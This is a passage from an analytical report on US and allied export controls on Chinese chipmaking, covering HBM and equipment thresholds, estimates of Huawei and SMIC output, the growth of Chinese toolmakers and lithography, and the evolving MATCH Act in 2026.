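The December 2024 rule covers etching machines designed to make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. A machine that etched 5 micrometres a minute would fall outside this part of the rule, but it would take ten minutes to etch a hole 50 micrometres deep, compared with about seven minutes at the threshold speed. CXMT would therefore have to buy about 40% more machines for the same output.

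Under a wider restriction, American companies also need a licence to supply or service a fab that makes HBM. Such a fab counts as advanced, even if its individual dies come from an older process, because of the density of the finished stack. A 24 GB stack with an area of 110 mm² holds about 1.7 gigabits per square millimetre, six times the density at which BIS considers DRAM advanced.

The controls are weakest in Japan, where CXMT can still buy leading machines for making the vertical connections, according to Patel and colleagues. CXMT also stockpiled several years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List, but BIS did not list it that December. Controls on joining machines would achieve less, since older models can do the work more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT's difficulties with stacking come largely from inexperience, which export controls can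 prolong only by keeping foreign engineers away.

CXMT could also hand some of the work to Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu, which are building their own capacity for vertical connections and stacking. Restrictions on CXMT alone would leave those companies free to buy the machines.

Memory controls and equipment controls depend on each other. If the United States blocked Korean HBM but let CXMT buy every machine it wanted, CXMT would gain a protected market and the ban would soon lose most of its effect. If it blocked the machines but not the memory, Huawei could keep buying from Samsung. China's priorities suggest the combination has worked so far. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in trade talks in 2025, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

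### Building chips around slower memory

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would not be able to make 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is higher mainly because half of those chips are 950PRs, which need no HBM.

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where low bandwidth reduces performance the least. A data centre can use 950PRs to process prompts and 950DTs to generate the answers. If a service needed equal numbers of chips for the two stages, this division would halve the number of chips that required HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has a similar ratio of computing power to bandwidth, so American companies could divide the work in the same way.

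Slower memory is a poor substitute for HBM in decoding, the other half of the work. Serving leading language models on a large scale involves a great deal of decoding, as does training them by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the results. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for both. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips with such low bandwidth, although a continuing shortage of HBM could change those plans.

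The 950PR therefore weakens the memory control without defeating it. BIS cannot easily respond by lowering the density limit, because CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities and the extra licences would mainly affect foreign memory for phones and computers. Restricting the machines CXMT uses to make DRAM would affect this memory too, but it would also reduce the supply of ordinary DRAM during a worldwide shortage.

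## What Chinese factories can make under the controls

Most estimates treat memory as the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make in 2026. Every chip also needs logic dies, and China's supply of those depends on how many wafers SMIC and a few newer fabs can process and how many of the dies on them work.

### From wafers to finished chips

The output of a fab follows from three numbers:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

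Finished chips also need memory and packaging. For a chip with two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, the total is

finished chips = packaging yield × min(good dies / 2, memory stacks / 8)

provided the packaging plants have enough capacity. More wafers raise output only while logic dies are scarcer than memory.

A wafer is round and dies are rectangular, so some dies at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is

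dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. On a 300 mm wafer, that gives about 80 dies of 665 mm², the size in the 910C, or 143 dies of 400 mm², the size in the newer Ascend 950. With the same invented defect density as before, 0.2 per square centimetre, 26% of the large dies work and 45% of the small ones. One wafer therefore gives just over 21 good large dies or about 64 good small ones. The smaller dies add up to about 80% more working silicon, mostly because of the better yield and partly because they waste less of the edge.

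The table shows how many two-die AI chips SMIC could make in a year if it set aside 20,000 wafers a month for them. The figures don't account for packaging losses or limits on memory supply.

| Defects per cm² | Chips with 665 mm² dies | Chips with 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 million | 11.5 million |
| 0.2 | 2.6 million | 7.7 million |
| 0.26 | 1.7 million | 6.1 million |
| 0.5 | 0.35 million | 2.3 million |

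The third row comes from an Epoch AI example, which assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor work. Raising the defect rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cm² cuts the supply of 910C-type chips by 93% and that of 950-type chips by 80%. Huawei's move to smaller dies therefore raises its output on a good process and also reduces its losses on a bad one. Real yields can be higher than this model predicts, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

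Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. They must mean millions a year, because 20,000 wafers fit only 1.6 million of these large dies, even if every die works.

### SMIC's best process

SMIC's N+3 process is its third generation of 7 nm technology. SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, and compared it with a MediaTek chip made on TSMC's N6. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports measured densities of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. N+3 is thus slightly denser than N6, which uses EUV. But N6 is several generations old, and TSMC's N3P is about twice as dense as either.

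SMIC needs extra manufacturing steps to reach the density of its N+3 process. The finest wires on N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which takes quadruple patterning, while TSMC's N6 has a pitch of about 40 nm and needs only double patterning. Chips made on N+3 also use a lot of power. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on 1 watt. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better designs, so the comparison doesn't measure manufacturing alone. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* reports that N+3 is still well short of commercial 5 nm processes.

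STEEL Team and colleagues also estimated how far SMIC could go without EUV. A future N+4 might reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, close to TSMC's first 5 nm process, by shrinking the cells that make up the chip and using quadruple patterning on more layers. An N+5 might reach 164 million if SMIC learned to make electrical contacts on the back of the wafer. Each step looks feasible, but the difficulties add up, and the later processes would cost far more per wafer than TSMC processes of similar density. These are projections, since SMIC has not published a plan. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until the end of the decade.

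Huawei hopes to get around the limit by stacking one layer of logic on another, which it calls LogicFolding. It will try this on phone processors first, and Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip with stacked logic until 2030. Stacking lowers yield because both dies in a pair must work. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of all pairs will. On the same process, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and about 1% of pairs would. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing dies before joining them, but it would still need about 16 large dies to find two good ones. Few US controls cover the machines that join the layers, which is probably part of why Huawei chose this route.

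STEEL Team and colleagues report that the Chinese government directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry. Controls that target one company are less effective when others can run the same process, although Hua Hong would still need the machines.

### How many wafers China can process

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they called a conservative estimate. The 20,000 wafers in the example would be a third of the 2026 figure. SMIC also has to make phone processors on the same lines. Until recently these were the better business, because small dies yield well even on a poor process.

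Huawei is also building its own fabs. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and some reports suggested that its fabs together could outproduce SMIC in 2026. That forecast is probably too optimistic, because buying machines is much easier than running them well, but Huawei's fabs mean that SMIC's capacity alone understates what China may have by 2027.

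TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, puts SMIC's target for N+2 at 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. It estimates that the line could supply about 2.6 million AI chips a year against Chinese demand for 4.2 million. The column is a weak source because it gives Huawei 43% of the capacity but only 15,000 of the 70,000 wafers, which is 21%. It also puts SMIC's yield at just over 50% in 2025 without giving a die size. A 50% yield would mean about 0.1 defects per square centimetre on 665 mm² dies but 0.5 on a phone processor, which is the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table.

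The column does agree with other reports that chip designers are queuing for capacity at SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate limit on China's AI chips than design skill. SMIC ran at 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, with 90.8% of it from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). These company-wide figures include many older chips, so they are evidence of strong demand but don't measure how full the 7 nm lines are.

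Logic wafers could be in short supply even if memory is the bottleneck for Huawei's AI chips, provided SMIC's defect rate is high. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and with Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of chips survive packaging, their dies would take fewer than 8,000 wafers a month, and Huawei should have plenty of logic. At 0.5 defects, they would take about 42,000 wafers a month, most of them for the large 910C dies, and SMIC would have little capacity left for other customers.

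Both accounts can also be true, but of different companies. Huawei has a favoured position at SMIC and runs short of HBM before it runs short of wafers, while smaller designers may have secured memory but have to wait for wafers. As Chinese companies design more chips around slower memory that is easier to get, as Huawei did with the 950PR, wafer supply will matter more for everyone.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

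Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei to produce 1.5 million. On paper, Nvidia's chips would have as much computing power as 23 million Nvidia H100s, and Huawei's as much as 880,000.

The conversion divides a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion and counts as half an H100, so 1.07 million of them equal about 540,000 H100s. The 910C can't process 8-bit numbers directly, so Epoch AI compared its speed on 16-bit numbers instead. The 430,000 chips of this type account for the other 340,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.8 each. Nvidia's average chip counts as 3.9 H100s, nearly seven times the Ascend average. Nvidia also makes about four times as many chips, so their total computing power is about 26 times as large.

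With the 950, Huawei gave up performance per chip to get more computing power from each wafer. Each 950 counts as fewer H100-equivalents than the older 910C because it has only 800 mm² of logic instead of 1,330. But at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer of 950 dies supplies about 16 H100-equivalents, compared with about 8 for a wafer of 910C dies.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. The breakdown of Huawei's output by chip model is less certain than the total. Epoch AI also thinks that Huawei's immature software makes the gap wider in practice. It assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, still less than 5% of Nvidia's output.

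Forecasts for 2026 vary by a factor of almost 20, largely because they answer different questions:

| Forecast | Chips in 2026 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, memory limited | 250,000 to 300,000 | Huawei makes only 910Cs and uses only CXMT's HBM |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Huawei also uses slower memory, its stockpile and smuggled HBM |
| TMTPost | 2.6 million a year | All Chinese designers share SMIC's N+2 line, and memory is no obstacle |
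| Patel and colleagues, memory unlimited | More than 5 million | Huawei can pair every available logic die with HBM |

The last figure is what SMIC could make if the United States had not restricted memory. Making 5 million 910Cs would take about 39,000 wafers a month, roughly two-thirds of SMIC's advanced capacity, assuming 0.2 defects per square centimetre and no packaging losses. China would have had to make far fewer phone processors or move their production elsewhere. The forecast is best read as an upper limit on logic production.

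The first figure leaves out the 950PR, so it is too low for total output. But it may be about right for the chips most useful for running large models without foreign memory, since Epoch AI's own estimate of Ascend chips with Chinese HBM is 240,000.

Huawei's plans are more ambitious than any of these estimates. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Huawei said in September 2026 that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. Huawei aims to double performance with each generation, but Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950. Most of the improvement would then have to come from putting more silicon in each package. An earlier launch would give Chinese companies better chips sooner, but each chip would use more of SMIC's wafers, and launching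 early would not increase the supply of memory.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Its optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028 but 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output. Whether the controls are working depends partly on whether one cares about China's position relative to Nvidia or about how much computing power China has.

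### Machines from Chinese suppliers

SMIC's growth still relies on foreign machines, although Chinese toolmakers are catching up in some types. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, give Chinese companies' shares of the world market in 2025:

| Type of machine | Chinese share of world sales |
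|---|---|
| Polishing, which flattens the wafer between layers | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 9.8% |
| Lithography | 0.2% |

Chinese suppliers have an estimated 30% of the home market in etching, cleaning and deposition, and less than 1% in lithography. This assumes that Chinese toolmakers sell nearly everything at home and that Chinese fabs buy a third of the world's machines. Chinese suppliers' share of the world market for ion implanters rose by 2.8 percentage points in a single year, the largest gain for any type of Chinese machine, after five years of decline. They lost market share in all the main types of equipment for assembly, testing and packaging. Yole Group, a market research firm, finds that Chinese suppliers are also weak in inspection and measurement and in the machines that apply photoresist.

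Across all types, Chinese machines made up about 23% of Chinese fabs' equipment spending in 2025, according to figures from the Chinese research firm JW Insights in 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. Their share of the number of machines installed was 35%, up from 25% a year earlier. The share by number is higher because fabs buy Chinese machines mainly for easier and cheaper jobs. 이 describes the 35% as a share of all the machines in Chinese fabs, but it more likely covers machines installed during the year. To raise the share of all machines from 25% to 35% in one year, fabs would have had to increase their total stock by an implausible 40%, even if 60% of the new machines were Chinese.

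A fab's target for domestic equipment can also be misleading. The NAND maker YMTC wants Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of its equipment, but its most advanced products still depend on foreign machines, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026). A fab can reach 70% and still be unable to operate without foreign machines if the other 30% includes its scanners.

Chinese toolmakers are also working on the restricted machines. The etching specialist AMEC expects to finish developing more than 20 kinds of deposition machine that foreign companies may not freely export to China, and nearly 40 by 2029, according to *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap* on Invest in China, a government-backed site. Even after development is finished, a fab has to test a machine for months on real wafers before using it in production.

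Chinese equipment companies' finances suggest strong demand but hard competition. Nine of ten listed companies increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins (Hsiao 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). The two biggest profit increases came largely from items unrelated to selling equipment, so headlines about rising profits are poor evidence of technical success.

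### Chinese lithography

Lithography is the weakest part of the Chinese supply chain, although it made progress in 2026. In July, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, 2026) identified the company behind China's first production of immersion scanners as Shanghai Aishengna, which two state-owned shareholders set up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Aishengna has taken in teams from SMEE, China's older lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Its first customers were likely to include SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

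The production target for 2027 is only about 20 machines, but a good scanner processes a lot of wafers. In the earlier example of multi-patterning, an immersion scanner completed ten critical layers on eight wafers an hour. Twenty such scanners, running without a break, could do the same for about 115,000 wafers a month, more than all the advanced capacity Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027. At a quarter of that productivity, the total falls to about 29,000, and the example leaves out the less critical layers. So the number of machines matters less than how fast, accurate and reliable they are. Potkin's source said that the scanners needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts wrote that a handful of machines does not prove that the tools are fit for high-volume production.

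SMEE says it buys more than 90% of the key components of its front-end lithography systems in China (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). This would help SMEE survive a ban on foreign parts. But the share of local components does not show how fine a pattern the machines can print, and the remaining parts may be the hardest to make.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had assembled a prototype with components from older ASML machines. Asia Times adds that the prototype, in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It also reports that Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers in companies and institutes across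 the country. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, though people involved thought 2030 more realistic.

Generating the light is an achievement, but a production machine must also keep it bright for months, reflect it off nearly perfect mirrors, and align each layer to within a few nanometres. Parts salvaged from old ASML machines can help engineers learn how to do this, but China can't equip a series of new machines with them. In July 2026 Reuters still described production as years away, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to help SMIC until after 2030. Even 2030 would be fast, since ASML took many years to get from a prototype to volume production.

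### Orders and money from the state

Beijing helps Chinese toolmakers find customers as well as funding. Chipmakers that want to add capacity must buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The government has not published the rule. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* reports that officials waive it for advanced fabs because Chinese companies can't supply enough suitable machines, especially for lithography. The rule therefore mainly affects fabs that make older chips, where Chinese toolmakers can gain experience to use later in more demanding processes.

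Public money supports several parts of the chip supply chain. Patel and colleagues report that the third phase of China's national chip fund (the "Big Fund") began in May 2024 and put $2 billion into CXMT, and that SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion. State-owned companies provided all of Aishengna's capital. State investors can accept years of losses, which helps explain why so many Chinese toolmakers keep growing on thin margins.

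### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Opponents of equipment controls often argue that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers more than any subsidy. China had pressed its companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were better. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls gave companies a new reason to buy Chinese chips, the risk of losing foreign supply altogether. Chipmakers face the same risk when they buy foreign machines, so it is plausible that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers in this way.

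China began its most ambitious programme for chips and chipmaking equipment in 2014 and 2015, years before the controls, and its 2015 roadmap set targets for both. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* concludes that the controls led to neither the programme's goal nor its generous support. It cites a September 2024 review by Bernstein Research, which found that China would probably beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. After two years of tough controls, the equipment industry was still not ahead of the 2015 plan.

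The evidence from market shares is less clear. The table combines figures for 2020 and 2023 from the House Select Committee on the CCP, for 2021, 2024 and 2025 from 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026), and for the home market in 2025 from 이.

| Year | Chinese toolmakers' share of world market | Share of home market |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Below 1.6% | Below 7% |
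| 2021 | 1.2% | |
| 2023 | 3.2% | 14% |
| 2024 | 5.6% | |
| 2025 | 6.5% | 23% |

The world share grew faster after 2023 than before in percentage points, but more slowly in proportional terms, by about 43% a year from 2023 to 2025 compared with 63% from 2021 to 2023. The sources may define the market differently. 24/7 Wall St., an investor site, puts the world market at only $41.4 billion for 2025, while the industry association SEMI expected sales of $133 billion for all chipmaking equipment.

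The share of equipment that Chinese fabs buy from domestic suppliers can also rise without those suppliers becoming more capable. Hypothetically, if the fabs buy $8 billion of Chinese machines and $32 billion of foreign ones, the domestic share is 20%. If a ban then removes $12 billion of the foreign purchases, the share rises to 29% without one additional Chinese machine. Falling foreign purchases don't explain the gains up to 2024, because Chinese purchases from the five big foreign toolmakers grew by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, so Chinese suppliers were gaining share in a fast-growing market. But they may explain part of the later gains, because China's share of ASML's sales fell from 36% in 2024 to about 16% in the first half of 2026.

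The most suggestive evidence that the controls mattered comes from polishing machines. China's share of the world market for them rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, according to CSET's earlier analysis, just after American companies lost the right to supply advanced Chinese fabs freely. The share then rose only to 12.6% by 2025, which looks more like one large shift in orders than a lasting acceleration. But polishing machines are simpler than most fab equipment, and the countrywide list did not cover them. Hwatsing, the Chinese market leader, may just have had a good product ready when the controls arrived.

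CSIS compares industries and finds that China made the most progress where there were no export controls, and that market size and technical difficulty predict progress better than controls do. This is useful evidence against the idea that each ban creates a Chinese champion, but weaker evidence that controls slow China down, because governments deliberately restrict the most difficult technologies, where progress would have been slow anyway.

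South Korea is a rough comparison. It also wants its chipmakers to buy local equipment but faces no foreign controls, and the share of local machines in its fabs has stayed at about 20%, according to 이. China's share rose by ten percentage points in a year. Something specific to China drove the increase, but Chinese fabs had large subsidies and political instructions as well as foreign restrictions, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

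By 2026 the worldwide boom in AI chips had created a shortage of chipmaking equipment, which became another important cause of the growth in Chinese toolmakers' sales. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026) attributes the growth to both the shortage and American restrictions, and reports that the wait for some foreign machines reached 24 months. A Chinese fab that needed an etching machine quickly might have bought a local one even without American controls. The most recent sales gains are therefore the least useful for judging the effect of the controls.

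An econometric study could compare machines under control with those that are not:

effect = (change in Chinese share, controlled machines) − (change in Chinese share, other machines)

Comparing the two groups works only if both would have followed the same path without controls, and lithography and polishing clearly would not have. The restrictions on advanced fabs also apply to ordinary machines, so neither group is unaffected. Fabs stockpiled foreign equipment before each new rule, which first lowers the Chinese share and later raises it. Beijing's 50% requirement is harder still to classify, because its effects count as effects of the controls only if officials adopted it in response to them rather than as a further step in the 2015 plan.

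Comparing individual fabs would better show whether the controls sped up the switch to Chinese machines. YMTC lost its American engineers in October 2022, while other Chinese memory fabs making older products kept theirs. If YMTC then switched much faster than those fabs did for the same production steps, the controls would be the most likely reason. YMTC's 70% target is consistent with that, but it proves little without the other fabs' purchase records.

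Controls very probably led Chinese fabs to try local etching, cleaning, deposition and polishing machines sooner, and the resulting orders helped toolmakers improve. CSET's *Rewiring the Chip Landscape* credits both state funding and foreign restrictions. Market shares don't show how many years this saved. *Global Times* quotes observers who call the move to Chinese suppliers irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, relaxing the controls would not restore China's dependence on foreign suppliers, and tightening them would add little to its motivation to switch.

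Progress in etching and deposition machines does not settle what happens in lithography, on which the rest depends. China had strong reasons to want its own scanners before 2022. The controls on ASML strengthened those reasons, but also denied Chinese engineers the best machines, parts and training. American Affairs (2026) argues that Chinese toolmakers are already on the rise and will have a dramatic effect on the world industry by 2030. That is a reasonable forecast for etching and deposition, but for lithography it depends on whether Aishengna's scanners can run day after day in a fab that needs them to make 7 nm chips.

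## Getting allied suppliers to apply the same controls

Until Chinese scanners can do that, SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers have to buy scanners from the Netherlands or Japan, whose governments decide which machines may be exported. The United States has spent years persuading both governments to allow fewer of them. In 2026 Congress took up a bill that would give the two governments a deadline.

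### What the Netherlands and Japan restrict

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to China, reportedly for SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the government let the licence lapse in 2019. It has not allowed an EUV shipment to China since. The Netherlands needed no new law to block these exports, because the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had already put EUV machines on their shared control list.

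Restricting older machines required new rules. In January 2023, less than four months after the first US controls on chipmaking equipment, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement in Washington. They never published it, but the Netherlands and Japan soon changed their regulations.

Japan's rules came first, and since 23 July 2023 its exporters have needed permission to ship 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. A simpler procedure covers shipments to 42 friendly countries and territories, but not to China. The rules don't name China, and the government said they did not target any particular country. In September 2024 Japan added to the list the technology for making the newest kind of transistor and some electron microscopes used to analyse chips.

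The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September 2023. They cover ASML's more accurate immersion scanners and some deposition machines of the kind made by ASM International, another Dutch company. A year later the government added the less accurate NXT:1970i and 1980i. This ended the US licence requirement for sending those two models to China's advanced fabs and returned the decision to the Dutch government. Since April 2025 the rules have also covered inspection and measurement machines.

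The Netherlands and Japan still allow a lot of trade. ASML can sell dry lithography machines to most Chinese buyers without a Dutch licence, and the Dutch government has licensed many sales of the 1980i. Tokyo Electron can sell CXMT the etching machines it needs for high-bandwidth memory. Both companies also service machines in advanced Chinese fabs. The main difference from the American system is that neither country has an equivalent of the US rule covering almost anything going to an advanced fab. Their lists describe machines, so a machine that is not listed can normally go to SMIC as freely as to a maker of car chips.

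### When only one country bans a sale

Suppose a Chinese fab plans to spend $1 billion on etching machines, $600 million with Lam Research and $400 million with Japan's Tokyo Electron. (These figures are invented.) The United States bans Lam's sales, and Tokyo Electron has the capacity to fill 80% of the lost orders. The fab goes without $120 million worth of machines, or 12% of what it planned to buy. Lam loses $600 million in sales, of which $480 million goes to Tokyo Electron.

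If Japan imposed the same ban, the fab would lose access to all the foreign machines. Even if Chinese toolmakers could replace half of them, the fab would still be short $500 million worth of equipment. Japan's cooperation would make the ban about four times as effective in this example, and Lam would no longer lose its orders to a Japanese competitor.

Between 2022 and 2024, American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies fell, while the combined sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron rose. However, of those two, only Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials.

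A ban on selling lithography machines that covered only American companies would achieve nothing, because none of them makes the machines. A ban by the Netherlands alone would give Japan's Nikon, which also makes immersion scanners, a chance to win some of the Dutch company ASML's customers. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others, because if it acts first, its companies lose sales and the ban may do little to limit what China can buy.

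### The MATCH Act as introduced

The MATCH Act is meant to make supplier countries act together. Its Senate sponsors, Democrat Andy Kim and Republican Pete Ricketts, want to stop the United States and its partners from selling adversaries "chokepoint" machines "that they cannot build themselves," according to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Kim's office.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill, introduced on 2 April 2026, sets this timetable, counted from the day it becomes law:

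1. **At once:** US diplomats begin asking allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls.
2. **Within 60 days:** The Commerce and State Departments, working with Defense and Energy, list the machines and fabs that the Act covers. They repeat this review every year.
3. **Within 90 days:** They brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might persuade the allies.
4. **Within 150 days:** They certify that every supplier country has adopted the controls, or name the countries that have not. BIS also has to close any gaps in its own controls on American machines by this date.
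5. **If any country has not acted:** The US government imposes the controls itself, by claiming jurisdiction over that country's machines or by restricting the American components in them.

The departments can extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certify that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If an ally adopts the controls later, the departments can lift the American ones, but they must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own.

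The bill covers every machine that already needs a US licence for export to anywhere in China. It adds all immersion scanners, machines that etch at very low temperatures, and the deposition and etching machines that make vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory. It also adds all machines that deposit cobalt, although BIS dropped its own cobalt entry in 2023. Beyond this minimum, the departments must add any machine or component that China does not make in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

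The covered fabs include all Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced-node chips, and every facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. They also include facilities of these companies' affiliates and of anyone who has a joint venture, research agreement or "similar type of arrangement" with them. Read literally, this would cover all of Samsung's fabs, including those in South Korea, if Samsung agreed to develop a machine with a Chinese toolmaker.

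The bill would exempt from the new controls any fab that exists when it becomes law, as long as a company from outside China and the other listed countries owns and operates the fab. This would cover the existing Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC fabs in China. A new Samsung fab there would not qualify, and an existing one would lose its exemption if Samsung sold it to a Chinese buyer.

The Act would expire after five years, although obligations that had already arisen under it would continue.

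### How the bill changed

The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same deadlines as the original House bill but is more accommodating to allies in some respects. It calls a diplomatic agreement, including "positive incentives", the best and most sustainable way to align controls. Before imposing controls on allies' exports, the departments must certify, separately for each supplier country, that they have exhausted diplomacy with it and that further delay would materially harm US national security. The bill does not specify what happens if officials believe more time for talks would not cause such harm and so cannot honestly make the certification.

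The Senate bill is stricter because it has no expiry date. It also makes it hard to exempt a machine on the grounds that China already makes it. To qualify, China must make enough of the machines to meet 75% of demand from all the countries of concern, and an advanced chipmaker elsewhere must be as willing to use them as the market leader's. Chinese suppliers had about 30% of their home market for etching machines in 2025, so few etching machines are likely to qualify.

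The House sponsors of the MATCH Act softened their bill within weeks. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes the changes to objections from allies and American technology companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then passed the bill as part of a group of export control bills, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. In June its sponsor offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

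| | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | House text for the defence bill, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | Same | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under US restrictions |
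| Partners of those companies | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

The June text reduces the minimum list of machines to those under countrywide control and immersion scanners. Huawei's and Hua Hong's advanced fabs would still be covered, but no longer because of who owns them. The text also lets the departments give Congress their certifications confidentially, so an ally could tighten its licensing without announcing it to Beijing.

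In July, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) posted a news report on plans to put the MATCH Act and two AI chip bills into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. In August, Semafor reported that the three bills faced White House opposition. Three conservative groups had just urged House leaders to keep the bills in the final defence bill.

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the defence bill that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill includes the MATCH Act and would press allies to stop maintaining machines in Chinese fabs. The article does not mention the deadlines or the licensing policy, on which the earlier versions differ most. If the president signed the bill on 31 December, a 150-day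 deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 28 August. With the June text's extension, allies would have until 27 October.

The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes. The day before, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that it might be delayed until the new year. But AIAIAI.FYI cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on course to pass the controls within days. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, put the MATCH Act's chance of passing at more than 90%, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma* (2026).

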